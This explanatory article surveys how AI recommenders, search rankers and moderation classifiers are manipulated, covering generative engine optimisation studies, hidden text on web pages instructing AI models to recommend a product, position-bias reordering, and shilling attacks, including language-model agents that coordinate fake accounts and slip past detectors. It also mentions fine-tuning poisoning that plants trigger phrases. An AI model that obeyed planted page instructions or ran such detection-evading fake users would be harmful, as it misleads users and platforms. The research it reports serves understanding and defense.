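# Manipulating the AI Models That Rank, Recommend and Moderate Content

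## How recommenders, rankers and moderators decide what people see

Recommender systems, search engines and content moderation systems determine which posts, products and web pages people see, and in what order. A recommender fills a feed or a "you might also like" panel without a search query. A search ranker orders the results of a query. A moderation classifier estimates whether a post breaks a platform's rules, which helps determine whether the post stays up and how widely it is shown. Machine-learning models do most of this work, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, do a growing share. Sellers, campaigners and propagandists all benefit from ranking higher, so they have a constant incentive to manipulate these systems.

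People were manipulating search rankings long before language models. Early search engines judged a page largely by the words on it, so site owners stuffed their pages with popular search terms. Google also gave weight to links, so a page ranked higher for a phrase if enough other pages used that phrase in links pointing to it. Pranksters and activists soon learned to place such links together, a practice called link bombing. In 1999 a search for "more evil than Satan himself" brought up Microsoft's homepage first. By the mid-2000s "miserable failure" led to the official biography of George W. Bush on Google, Yahoo and MSN. Link bombers could change the rankings by adding links to their own pages, without breaking into a search engine.

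Google was reluctant to correct such results by hand, and in January 2007 it changed its indexing so that these searches mostly returned articles about the prank. In a nastier variant, a company bought spammy links to a competitor's site so that the search engine would penalize the competitor. Andrei Broder, chief scientist of the search engine AltaVista, had already named the field "adversarial information retrieval" in 2000.

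### Recommenders

The classic recommendation method, collaborative filtering, uses people's ratings of items rather than the content of the items. Suppose a bookshop wants to guess how Anna would rate a novel she has not read. Its software finds customers whose past ratings resemble hers and averages their ratings of the novel, giving the closest matches the most weight. If Ben (similarity 0.9) gave the novel five stars and Carla (similarity 0.3) gave it two, the prediction is (0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 4.25 stars. When an item is new, the prediction depends on very few people's ratings, which is one reason fake profiles can be worth creating.

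Large social feeds use the same kind of evidence but predict actions instead of star ratings. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version assembles its main feed. When a user opens the app, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts match the user's apparent interests. A model then estimates, for each post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum:

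score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Further multipliers adjust the result. With the code's default settings, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps about 56% of its score (0.75 × 0.75). Filters drop posts that are over 48 hours old or that the viewer has already seen. If the operator switches them on, other filters remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content.

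According to the description X (2026) published with a later release, the system still uses a weighted sum of predicted actions, but a model adapted from Grok now makes the predictions from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. The predicted actions include blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights, so a post ranks lower if the model predicts that people will report it.

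### AI search: retriever, reranker, generator

An AI shopping assistant or search engine usually writes its answer from documents it has just looked up, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a typical three-stage version from Amazon product listings. A shopper might ask such a system for a "light cabin suitcase that survives budget airlines".

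The retriever runs first. It has to search the whole catalogue quickly, so it uses a test that takes little computation. One common method, BM25, scores each listing by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. The other, dense retrieval, turns the question and every listing into lists of numbers and finds the listings whose numbers are closest to the question's, so "carry-on" can match "cabin suitcase". In Yin and colleagues' pipeline, the ten best matches go on to the next stage.

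Those ten listings go to the reranker, here a language model instructed to order them by relevance. It uses far more computation per listing than the retriever, but it can take into account that a suitcase described as "lightweight" weighs four kilos. The top five go to the generator, a language model that also receives the question. It writes a reply naming three suitcases, and the shopper sees only that reply.

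Real services may rewrite a shopper's question before ranking products, or use star ratings and sales figures that a seller cannot easily forge. Sellers cannot inspect any of this, and some researchers work with a simpler version. *E-GEO* (2025), a test of product-text rewriting, models the shopping assistant as one language model that orders ten listings, and compares a product's position before and after someone rewrites its description.

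Because of the cut-offs, a small change in rank can matter a great deal. On a traditional results page, the sixth link was less visible than the fifth, but a patient reader could still find it. In the pipeline above, the sixth listing never reaches the generator, so it can't appear in the answer. The fifth would have a 60% chance of appearing even if the generator picked its three listings at random. A seller therefore gains nothing by climbing from ninth to sixth, but moving from sixth to fifth makes it possible to appear in the answer and pushes another seller's suitcase out of the top five. An average improvement in rank can hide both failures and successes of this kind.

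### Moderation: a score and a threshold

Moderation systems separate prediction from action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a second system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. The simplest way to turn predictions into actions is to set thresholds on the model's score. A platform might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to reviewers, and leave the rest alone.

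Wherever the platform puts the threshold, the system will make two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent post that the system acts against, and a false negative is a violating post that it misses. If 100 out of 10,000 posts break the rules, a system with a high threshold might remove 60 of them, along with 5 innocent posts. With a lower threshold, it might remove 90 violating posts and 60 innocent ones. It would then miss 10 violating posts instead of 40, but make twelve times as many wrongful removals. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold reduces one kind while increasing the other.

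In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down, and said that they would catch less bad material as a result. Meta also planned to drop most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. In the following months, the share of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta attributed the rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more such content, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

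Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because their denominators differ. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at under 0.1% of everything people posted. The two figures can both be correct, because the system took no action on nearly all of those posts. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that the technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before any user reports it, but this figure leaves out violations that both the technology and users missed.

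Classifiers have long had trouble with small edits. Meta gives the example of a false health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. People can tell at a glance that the first two make the same claim and the third does not, but a classifier may treat the screenshot as different or the true headline as the same.

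Language models handle such context better, but they are slow and expensive to run on every post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that use small, fast classifiers for most posts and keep the language model for sarcasm, coded language and other doubtful cases. Meta plans to have AI take over enforcement in an area once it has consistently outperformed the existing system in tests, while people still make the final decision on matters such as appeals against a disabled account (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026).

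### AI judges and stored memory

An AI judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to compare chatbot answers. Moderators can use one by giving it a definition of, say, harassment and asking whether a post fits it. The model needs no special training, so a judge is easy to set up, but the wording of the prompt can change its verdict. Kath and colleagues report an experiment in which a model rated the same veiled insult harmful under one prompt and neutral under another.

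Stored memory consists of notes that an assistant keeps about a user between conversations. The software adds relevant notes to later requests, so a remark in March about disliking hard-shell luggage can affect a suitcase recommendation in June. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests language models as personal rerankers, which order a pool of candidates according to what the system has learned about someone across several platforms. A false note could tilt every later answer on its subject.

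### Two measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, such as promoting an item, burying it or getting it past a filter. If a seller doctors 50 listings to get them recommended and 20 of them are, the rate is 40%. The rate can vary widely depending on what counts as the intended result. Yin and colleagues tested one method on 200 shopping questions, each time altering a listing that the reranker had originally ranked tenth. The altered listing reached the reranker in 91% of cases, the generator in 62.5% and the final recommendations in 48%.

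nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over ten results) measures the quality of the whole list. Each relevant item earns points that shrink with its position *i*, according to the formula 1/log₂(*i* + 1). First place is worth 1, second 0.63, third 0.50 and fourth 0.43. Dividing the total by the best total possible gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a search has exactly three relevant products and they hold the top three places: the list earns 2.13 points out of a possible 2.13, and nDCG@10 is 1. If an attacker pushes an irrelevant product into first place and the three good ones slide down to second, third and fourth, they earn 1.56 points and the score falls to 0.73. Where some items are more relevant than others, the better ones earn proportionally more.

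The two measures can give opposite results. If the attacker only swaps the first product with the third, and both are equally relevant, nDCG@10 stays at 1 even though the attack has worked perfectly. A high score means that the list is still useful to the shopper, even if someone has tampered with it.

### Where someone can intervene

There are four places to push on these systems, and they differ mainly in who can reach them.

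Nearly anyone can influence these systems through the content they write, as the link bombers did. Sellers write their own product descriptions, site owners write their own pages, and anyone with an account can post or comment. This text passes through retrievers, rerankers, generators or classifiers, so the writers have some influence at each stage without special access.

User behaviour is almost as open. Ratings, likes, follows and reports come from ordinary accounts, and a person can run many accounts or pay others to use theirs. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code still includes a reputation score that applies PageRank, Google's original method of counting links, to who follows whom.

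Stored and training data are harder to reach. Employees, contractors and data suppliers can alter them directly, but outsiders can usually do so only through what a system collects, which may include public web pages, user activity and reviewers' past decisions. The user and the operator can change an assistant's memory, and so can the writers of web pages if the assistant saves material from pages it reads. A small amount of bad data can be enough. Kath and colleagues cite work in which changing 1% of the examples used to fine-tune a model planted trigger phrases that made it produce harmful output.

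Only the operator and its staff have access to its settings, which include thresholds, ranking weights and the switches that turn whole components on or off. Outsiders can rarely check them. In the 2025 X code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, all 30 ranking weights default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere. The weights appeared to be missing again from the newer code X published in January 2026, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. X did publish weights that August, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weight for a reply had dropped from 13.5 to 5.0.

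Changing one weight can reorder a feed even when the posts stay the same. The 2023 weights were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted 27 times as much. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, and a second has a 50% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives the first post 0.59 and the second 0.52, so the first ranks higher. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the like weight stays at 0.5, the scores become 0.25 and 0.35, and the second post ranks higher.

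## What counts as subverting a ranking

Changing what a system surfaces counts as subverting a ranking only if the change is deliberate, undisclosed, and made by a route that the system's stated purpose does not allow. Most of what people do to rank well online is harmless and falls outside this definition.

Intent rules out accidents, such as a model's tendency to favour whatever comes first in a list. Disclosure rules out labelled advertising. A shoe shop that buys the top slot on a results page has changed the ranking, but shoppers can see from the "sponsored" label why the shoes are there. The route rules out honest optimisation, where a seller rises in the ranking by offering more of what the system is supposed to reward, such as an accurate description.

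Disclosure has to reach the people who rely on the result, so a note that only a web developer would find does not count. The stated purpose is what the operator tells the public its system does, including any rules it publishes. An owner can also subvert its own ranking, as when a shop promises the most relevant products but quietly favours its own brand.

### Google's rules for AI answers

In its *Spam policies for Google web search*, Google defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its systems into featuring content prominently. The definition now expressly includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. Google made the change on 15 May 2026, and it applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Among other things, site owners may not:

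- show a search engine one page and visitors another;
- hide text from people, for instance by printing it white on white;
- pay for links that count towards ranking;
- churn out pages that add little for users, whether or not AI wrote them;
- put outside content on a respected site mainly to borrow that site's standing.

Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google enforces its rule against pages that exploit their host site's reputation less strictly in the European Economic Area, where it may rank such pages separately from their host but no longer penalises them manually.

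Whether a paid link counts as spam can depend on its label. A company may buy a link as an advertisement if the page's code marks it as sponsored, but it breaks the rules if it buys the same link to improve its ranking and leaves out the mark.

In a separate guide to appearing in AI answers, Google warns that writing a page for every variation of a question, mainly to manipulate the answers, counts as mass-produced content. It is gentler about "inauthentic mentions", where a firm arranges for other sites to mention it. It lists these among the tactics that site owners can ignore because they help less than people think, alongside harmless ones such as special files for AI models. A bought mention with an unmarked link breaks the rule on paid links, but it is less clear which specific rule covers one without a link.

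### Hard cases

A seller whose suitcase listing consists of "Great bag!!! Top quality!!!" replaces this with the weight, dimensions and price. She does it to rank higher and tells nobody, but this is legitimate, because a shopping assistant is supposed to match products to questions and the new listing gives it the information to do so. If she gives the weight as two kilos when it is four, she is subverting the ranking, because the system is meant to compare real suitcases and she has given it a false description of hers.

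A firm that publishes "The ten best hot tubs", with its own tub at number one, is a harder case that depends on disclosure. If the list appears under the name of a supposedly independent reviewer, the firm is subverting the ranking, since it has disguised an advertisement as an outside opinion. If the list is on the firm's own site, visitors can see who wrote it and discount it. But an AI assistant may summarize it as "widely rated the best" without saying who did the rating. Under the definition, it is unclear whether the firm has then subverted the ranking, because it disclosed its interest and the assistant left that out.

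A page that hides text telling AI models to recommend its product is clearly subverting the ranking. Shoppers cannot see the text, and search services use pages as sources of information, not instructions. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, warns that hidden instructions are already influencing which vendors assistants choose. But some content that shoppers cannot see is legitimate. Google allows text that only screen readers pick up, and it recommends structured data, which is machine-readable code that states facts such as a product's price. A hidden command is different because it tries to dictate the system's decision instead of describing the product, as structured data does.

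Finally, suppose a hotel asks only its happiest guests to post reviews. The hotel is acting deliberately, and future guests do not know about the selection, so whether this counts as subversion depends on the route. It is subversion if the review site forbids selective invitations, and marketing if the site permits them. If the site has no rule, the definition gives no clear answer, because the average score is supposed to reflect what guests in general think, but every review is a real guest's true opinion.

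*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, sets four tests that a text must pass to count as acceptable optimization. Its facts must remain true after rewriting; its statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable; it must inform the reader and give the model no hidden commands; and it must disclose its commercial intent and treat competitors fairly. These tests give the same verdicts on the suitcase and the hidden command. They help less with the hotel, because they examine only the text, and the hotel misleads people by choosing who gets to write.

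### What rewriting can achieve

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO*. They had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways: adding statistics, quotations or citations; making the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative; or inserting technical terms, unusual words or extra keywords from the query. For each query, they gave the top five Google results to GPT-3.5 Turbo and had it write an answer with citations. Then they rewrote one of the pages and compared the answers before and after.

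Their main measure was a page's share of the answer, with early sentences counting for more:

score = Σ (words in a sentence citing the page × e^(−position of the sentence / *N*)) / total words in the answer

Here *N* is the number of sentences. In an answer with four sentences of equal length, a citation in the first counts about 2.1 times as much as one in the last. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five pages' shares added up to 100%.

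An unaltered page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, which is the source of the "up to 40%" figure the industry often quotes. Statistics raised the share to 25.2%, fluent prose to 24.7% and citations to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

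In this frozen-context test, the model received all five pages regardless of what they contained, so the result doesn't show whether a search system would have found them. Martinez points out that even for Perplexity, the researchers uploaded the pages as files. They did not measure clicks or sales, and they did not strictly require the added statistics to be true.

Later tests have mostly been less encouraging for sellers. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early an answer cites a page instead of how many words it gives the page. With one model, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a statistically significant improvement, all of them in product recommendation, and none did with a second model.

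In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran an end-to-end test on 171,003 web documents. On average, rewriting the body of a page cut its chance of reaching the retriever's top 20 by 9%, its chance of staying in the reranker's top ten by 16% and its chance of being cited by 6%. The reranking figure overstates the harm because every test page started in the top ten and could only fall. The loss at retrieval occurred because the rewriting model replaced everyday words with grander ones, such as "sleeping" with "somnolence", which the keyword-based retriever could no longer match to people's questions. With dense retrieval, which compares meanings, the loss was only 2%. Editing titles, summaries and headings instead of the body improved the chance of retrieval by 22%.

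Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, found much larger effects in commercial assistants. They invented 80 brands and put six versions of each brand's product page online, an original and five rewrites with the same specifications. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the links and asked for a ranking. The page written with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text based on the rankings it receives, ranked first for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance. No other version ranked first for more than 12%. But Claude, which received the same text directly, ranked CORE's page first for under 3% of brands and the original first for 45%.

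A real seller could not honestly copy this experiment, because all five methods rewrote the customer reviews as well as the description. The method that added statistics was also allowed to invent them, and an automatic checker flagged all 80 of its descriptions for unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". When the researchers moved flagged products to the bottom, that method never won. The largest gains are therefore poor evidence for what a truthful rewrite can do.

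### Biases that nobody planted

Two biases affect these systems even without an attack. They do not count as subversion, because nobody intends them, but an attacker can exploit them.

A language model that reranks products can rank them differently depending on the order in which it reads them, which is called position bias. In *C-SEO Bench*, moving a retail product to the top of the list that the model reads improved its place in the answer by 2.77 positions on average, while the best text edit improved it by 0.36. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials in which they showed a model two sources and recorded which one it cited first. Four things were decisive for all six models they tested: staying on topic, giving a price, having a recent date and being listed first. A promotional tone had no consistent effect.

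Live assistants are sensitive to order too. Kong and colleagues found that CORE's pages won on ChatGPT for 94% of brands when their links came first and 74% when they came last. On Gemini, they won for 29% of brands when their links came first and 24% when they came last, but 83% when the researchers shuffled each brand's links. A simple preference for early links cannot explain the Gemini results, so order evidently also matters in less predictable ways.

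According to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), position bias probably comes from both the models' architecture and training data in which the relevant passages tend to appear early. Bito, Ren and He (2026) found in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that correcting the average advantage of each position can still leave a model's preferences dependent on the order of the list.

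Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, turned the bias into an attack. They gave rerankers 25 items and picked one that the user had shown no interest in. Without changing any item's text, they tried up to 50 random orders and kept the one that gave the target the highest rank. With films, this lifted 12% of targets from an average rank outside the top five into the top five. With books, the figure reached 57% for the most vulnerable model. An app that sends its own list of candidates to a shared ranking service can reorder the list this way, but an ordinary seller cannot.

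The other bias is a preference for text written by language models, which researchers call source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human passages with machine-written counterparts and found no consistent preference in retrievers that had not yet learned from examples of relevant answers. Training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions and answers, shifted the rankings towards the machine-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that this happens because certain surface features of the writing correlate with relevance in the training data, and retrievers learn to reward those features wherever they occur.

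*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword-based retrievers, by contrast, favour human-written documents when a person writes the query and machine-written documents when a language model has rephrased it. This matters for AI search because many services rephrase the query. Google's AI features, for example, generate several related searches from one question.

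A seller can exploit source bias just by having a chatbot rewrite a product description. Intent is then hard to establish, because a seller who only wants cleaner English may publish the same paragraph as one who wants the advantage that machine text gets.

### Is GEO just marketing?

The industry argues that GEO is search engine optimisation under a new name, and that businesses have always tried to present themselves well. Google partly agrees, and advises site owners that ordinary search optimisation still works for AI answers. Critics mostly accept clear product pages but object to methods like one that Evan Bailyn, who runs the agency First Page Sage, described to the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims, in a column carried by Mint. To make a client the answer to "What's the best hot tub for sciatica?", Bailyn's firm places a phrase such as "highest-rated for sciatica" on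 at least ten websites, typically owned by its other clients. The assistant is searching for independent opinion, and the agency has manufactured it. Unless those sites disclose the arrangement, this method meets all three conditions for subversion.

Defenders also argue that GEO helps small firms compete. Aggarwal and colleagues found some support for this. When they added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. But the test included only pages already in the top five, so it doesn't show that GEO helps small firms whose pages rank lower. The advantage may not last, either. As Puerto and colleagues increased the share of sellers using the same method, the average gain fell towards zero. Sellers would then be paying for the service without getting ahead of anyone, except perhaps firms too small to afford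 it.

A third premise is that customers are not harmed, because the recommended product is usually decent. Mims accepts that the top answer is probably a worthwhile option, but worries that nobody has verified it. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told him that a model is easier to sway on subjects it knows little about. Bailyn's clients are mostly obscure makers of specialised products, so his methods target the questions on which assistants are weakest. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions an extreme case in which a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend a deodorant brand that did not exist.

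The industry can reply that AI companies are able to protect their own systems from manipulation. Google says its AI features rely on ranking systems it has hardened against spam for years, and OpenAI says it works to detect suspect sources. Bailyn could not get ChatGPT to overlook a client's Chinese origins, because major news outlets had reported them. But that protection depends on independent coverage, which few makers of industrial fittings receive.

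The critics' strongest argument is about disclosure. A shopper can recognise a labelled advertisement and treat it with suspicion, but an AI answer can repeat a planted endorsement in the same neutral tone as everything else. Some of the harshest criticism comes from within the trade. SEO Sherpa's *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole That Gurus Have Been Selling* dismisses much of GEO as a profitable cottage industry of biased lists and manufactured mentions, though SEO Sherpa is itself a search optimisation agency that competes for the same clients. The comparison with ordinary marketing works for a seller who improves her own page under her own name, but not for an agency that hides who is behind the praise, because ordinary advertisers have to say who they are.

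## Fake users, fake ratings and fake plays

Someone who can open accounts on a shop or a streaming service can fake customers and their ratings, clicks and plays, rather than planting praise on other firms' websites one page at a time. Researchers call it a shilling attack when someone creates fake user profiles to make a recommender promote or demote an item. This is clearly subversion, because the recommender's operator presents its recommendations as a reflection of what other customers like, and these customers do not exist.

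People were faking ratings and reviews before researchers studied the practice. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, mention that eBay members were buying good feedback from each other, and that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting films with quotes from critics it had made up. In 2002 someone manipulated Amazon's recommender so that people who looked at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide were recommended a gay sex manual, according to Stanford researchers Van Roy and Yan. A few years later people could buy votes on the article-sharing site Digg, as Resnick and Sami note in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. People can use the same methods to manipulate the votes that rank chatbots on public leaderboards and the ratings that decide which Community Notes (X's crowd-written fact checks) are shown.

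### How the attack works

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, define the attack formally. Let *D* be the genuine data, meaning every rating or review by a real user. The attacker adds the fake users' data, *D*ₐ, so the recommender learns from the two together, *D*′ = *D* ∪ *D*ₐ. Write Φ(*D*)ₜ for how well the recommender treats the target item *t*, for example the rating it predicts. The attacker picks the fake users and their ratings to make this difference as large as possible:

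ΔΦ(*t*) = Φ(*D*′)ₜ − Φ(*D*)ₜ

That is a "push" attack. In a "nuke" attack, the attacker wants the difference to be as negative as possible, usually to make a competitor's product harder to find.

Take the bookshop that predicts Anna's ratings from those of similar customers. Two of them have rated a new thriller: one with similarity 0.8 gave it two stars, and one with similarity 0.6 gave it three. The prediction for Anna is:

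(0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 3.4 / 1.4 = 2.43

The thriller's author now opens three accounts, each with a similarity to Anna of 0.7, and has each of them give the book five stars:

(3.4 + 3 × 0.7 × 5) / (1.4 + 3 × 0.7) = 13.9 / 3.5 = 3.97

The shop would not have recommended the book to Anna, but now its predicted rating is about four stars. The attack works this well because so few people had rated the thriller. If twenty genuine customers with similarity 0.7 had given it the same average of 2.43, the three fakes would have raised the prediction only to 2.77.

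The difficult part is getting a similarity of 0.7. An account that has rated nothing except the thriller resembles nobody, so a fake profile needs ratings of other items too, which researchers call filler. There are three classic kinds of profile, and they differ in what the attacker needs to know:

- A random profile gives its filler items ratings scattered around the average for the whole system. The attacker needs only that average and the typical spread, and can estimate both from a small sample of users.
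- An average profile scatters each rating around that particular item's average. The attacker needs the average for every filler item, but many sites display it next to the item.
- A bandwagon profile gives top marks to a few very popular items and random ratings to the rest. The attacker needs to know what is popular, which a bestseller list will show.

### The first experiments

Lam and Riedl tried random and average profiles on data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. The data had about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, equal to between 0.3% and 1.3% of the number of real users, to promote or demote 22 films. The software gave little weight to pairs of users who had rated few of the same films, so Lam and Riedl had every fake user rate every film.

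Adding 100 average profiles raised the predicted ratings of the promoted films by 1.30 stars. Random profiles, which take less knowledge to create, raised them by 0.83. Lam and Riedl also counted how many of the 22 films appeared in each user's top 40 recommendations, because half of all browsing sessions on MovieLens ended within the first 40. Users had an average of 0.57 of these films in their top 40 before the attack and about 11.5 afterward.

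An item-based recommender resisted manipulation much better. It compares films with films, and predicts Anna's rating by averaging her own ratings of similar films. Fake users can change which films count as similar, but not how Anna rated them. Against this method, 100 average profiles raised predictions by only 0.47 stars, and even the most successful promotion left less than one target film in the average top 40. One attempt to demote the films with random profiles made the system recommend them more often.

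The operator would have struggled to notice the attack from its usual statistics. The average gap between predicted and actual ratings grew by at most 0.023 stars, because the attack targeted only 22 films out of thousands. But an operator who looked at individual accounts could have found the fake ones in minutes, because hardly any real person has rated 3,404 films. Much of the later research has focused on making fake users look like plausible customers.

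### Fake users built with AI

Gu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as fake customers who promote a target product. The attack needs no data from inside the recommender system. The model first invents a person who would plausibly want the product, with an age, a job and shopping habits. It then picks items from those the shop displays, and rates and reviews them as that person would. Its reviews of other products also mention qualities they share with the target, so that a recommender that uses review text will link them to it. In a test on such a recommender, the target appeared in the top ten recommendations of 1.12% of real users when the attack included written reviews, and 0.72% when it didn't.

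Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generated fake users with a diffusion model, the kind of system that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their model produces a list of items that each fake user has supposedly clicked on or rated. The target item and the habits of real people who chose it guide the process, and a training penalty keeps the fake users from all looking alike. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the recommender uses, but does need a quarter of its interaction data, which few outsiders could get.

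*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) describes fake users that work as a team. A language model coordinates the accounts over 18 rounds. Some accounts test how the system responds, some rate ordinary items to look normal, some promote the target and some rest. The model monitors the recommendations its accounts receive and eases off if the platform seems to be ignoring them. Nguyen and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it needs no access to the recommender's internal settings. However, their algorithm takes as input the complete table of real users' interactions, which a real attacker would seldom have, and against some recommenders it chooses items based on what the target's real customers have rated.

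The table below gives the main results. The hit rate is the share of genuine users whose top ten or top 50 recommendations include the target. The rows are not directly comparable, because the tests used different data, list lengths and numbers of fake users.

| Attack | Data | Fake users, relative to real ones | Hit rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model shoppers (Gu and colleagues) | Amazon books, car products and pet supplies | 5% | Top ten: 18.9% for books, the same as the best older attack; 6.2% for car products, against 3.2% | Two detectors did worse than on older attacks |
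| Diffusion model (Qiao and colleagues) | Two MovieLens sets and Douban, a Chinese film site | 1% | Top 50: from 0.01% to 2.12% in the best case, from 3.43% to 3.67% in the weakest | No detection rates |
| Coordinated agents (Nguyen and colleagues) | Six sets of film and product data | 0.5–3% | Top ten: from 0.18% to 4.0% on a small MovieLens set | Five detectors found 26–35% of the fakes, against 57–92% for older attacks |

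The gains are large compared with where the items started, but most are small in absolute terms. After the coordinated attack on MovieLens, the film was in the top ten for only 4% of users. The older attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran on the same recommender reached 1.4% at most. Reaching 4% of users can still be enough for a seller, because on a service with ten million users that is 400,000 people.

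Newer attacks are not always more effective. With pet supplies and one of the recommenders, the language-model shoppers got the target into 9.3% of top-ten lists, while a much simpler attack got it into 11.6%. The simpler attack gives the highest ratings to popular items and the lowest to everything else except the target.

The five detectors tested against the coordinated agents had an overall accuracy of only 33–40%. Together with the other published figures, this implies that about half the accounts in the test were fake and that the detectors flagged genuine accounts more often than fake ones. No platform would keep using a detector like that. The results show that these five detectors fail against the new attack as they stand, but a detector trained on teams of coordinated agents might do much better.

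Qiao and colleagues' fake users may be too uniform to pass as real ones. On one measure of how typical a profile is, they scored higher on average than real users and varied far less, whereas any real group of users includes some unusual ones. Platforms also hold information that these attacks do not imitate, such as people's age or occupation. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) point out that a profile made only of ratings is less effective and easier to detect if the recommender also uses such information. They generate fake ratings to fit these attributes, but their attacker must first build a working imitation of the target system.

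Nobody tried any of these attacks on a live service. The researchers added fake users to a public dataset, retrained a recommender on it and compared the results. The fake accounts did not have to pass a sign-up check, pay for anything or avoid detection by a fraud team. The datasets are also small. One that Qiao and colleagues used has 942 users, so 1% is nine accounts. On a service with 100 million users, 1% would be a million accounts. An attacker might need far fewer to promote an obscure item, as the example of Anna's thriller suggests, but these experiments don't show how many.

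### Fake plays on live services

The best evidence from live services comes from music streaming, where fake accounts can earn money directly. Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, made more than $8 million in royalties by using software to play songs he had uploaded. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and in October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison. It was the first federal criminal case of music streaming fraud, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

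Like the laboratory attacks, Smith's method was designed to look ordinary. A sudden rise in plays of one song could have set off the services' fraud detectors, so he spread the plays across a huge number of songs. From about 2018, the head of an AI music company helped him create hundreds of thousands of them.

He had up to 10,000 accounts playing his songs. In April 2023, they streamed the songs 80.9 million times through family plans on YouTube Music, Tom's Hardware reports in *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026). All of Taylor Swift's music got 9.3 million plays through such plans that month. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, 80.9 million plays would be only about 400 per song.

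Figures from the French streaming service Deezer suggest how common such fraud is. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads, according to Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026). These tracks account for only 1–3% of all streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, Music Business Worldwide reports in *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026).

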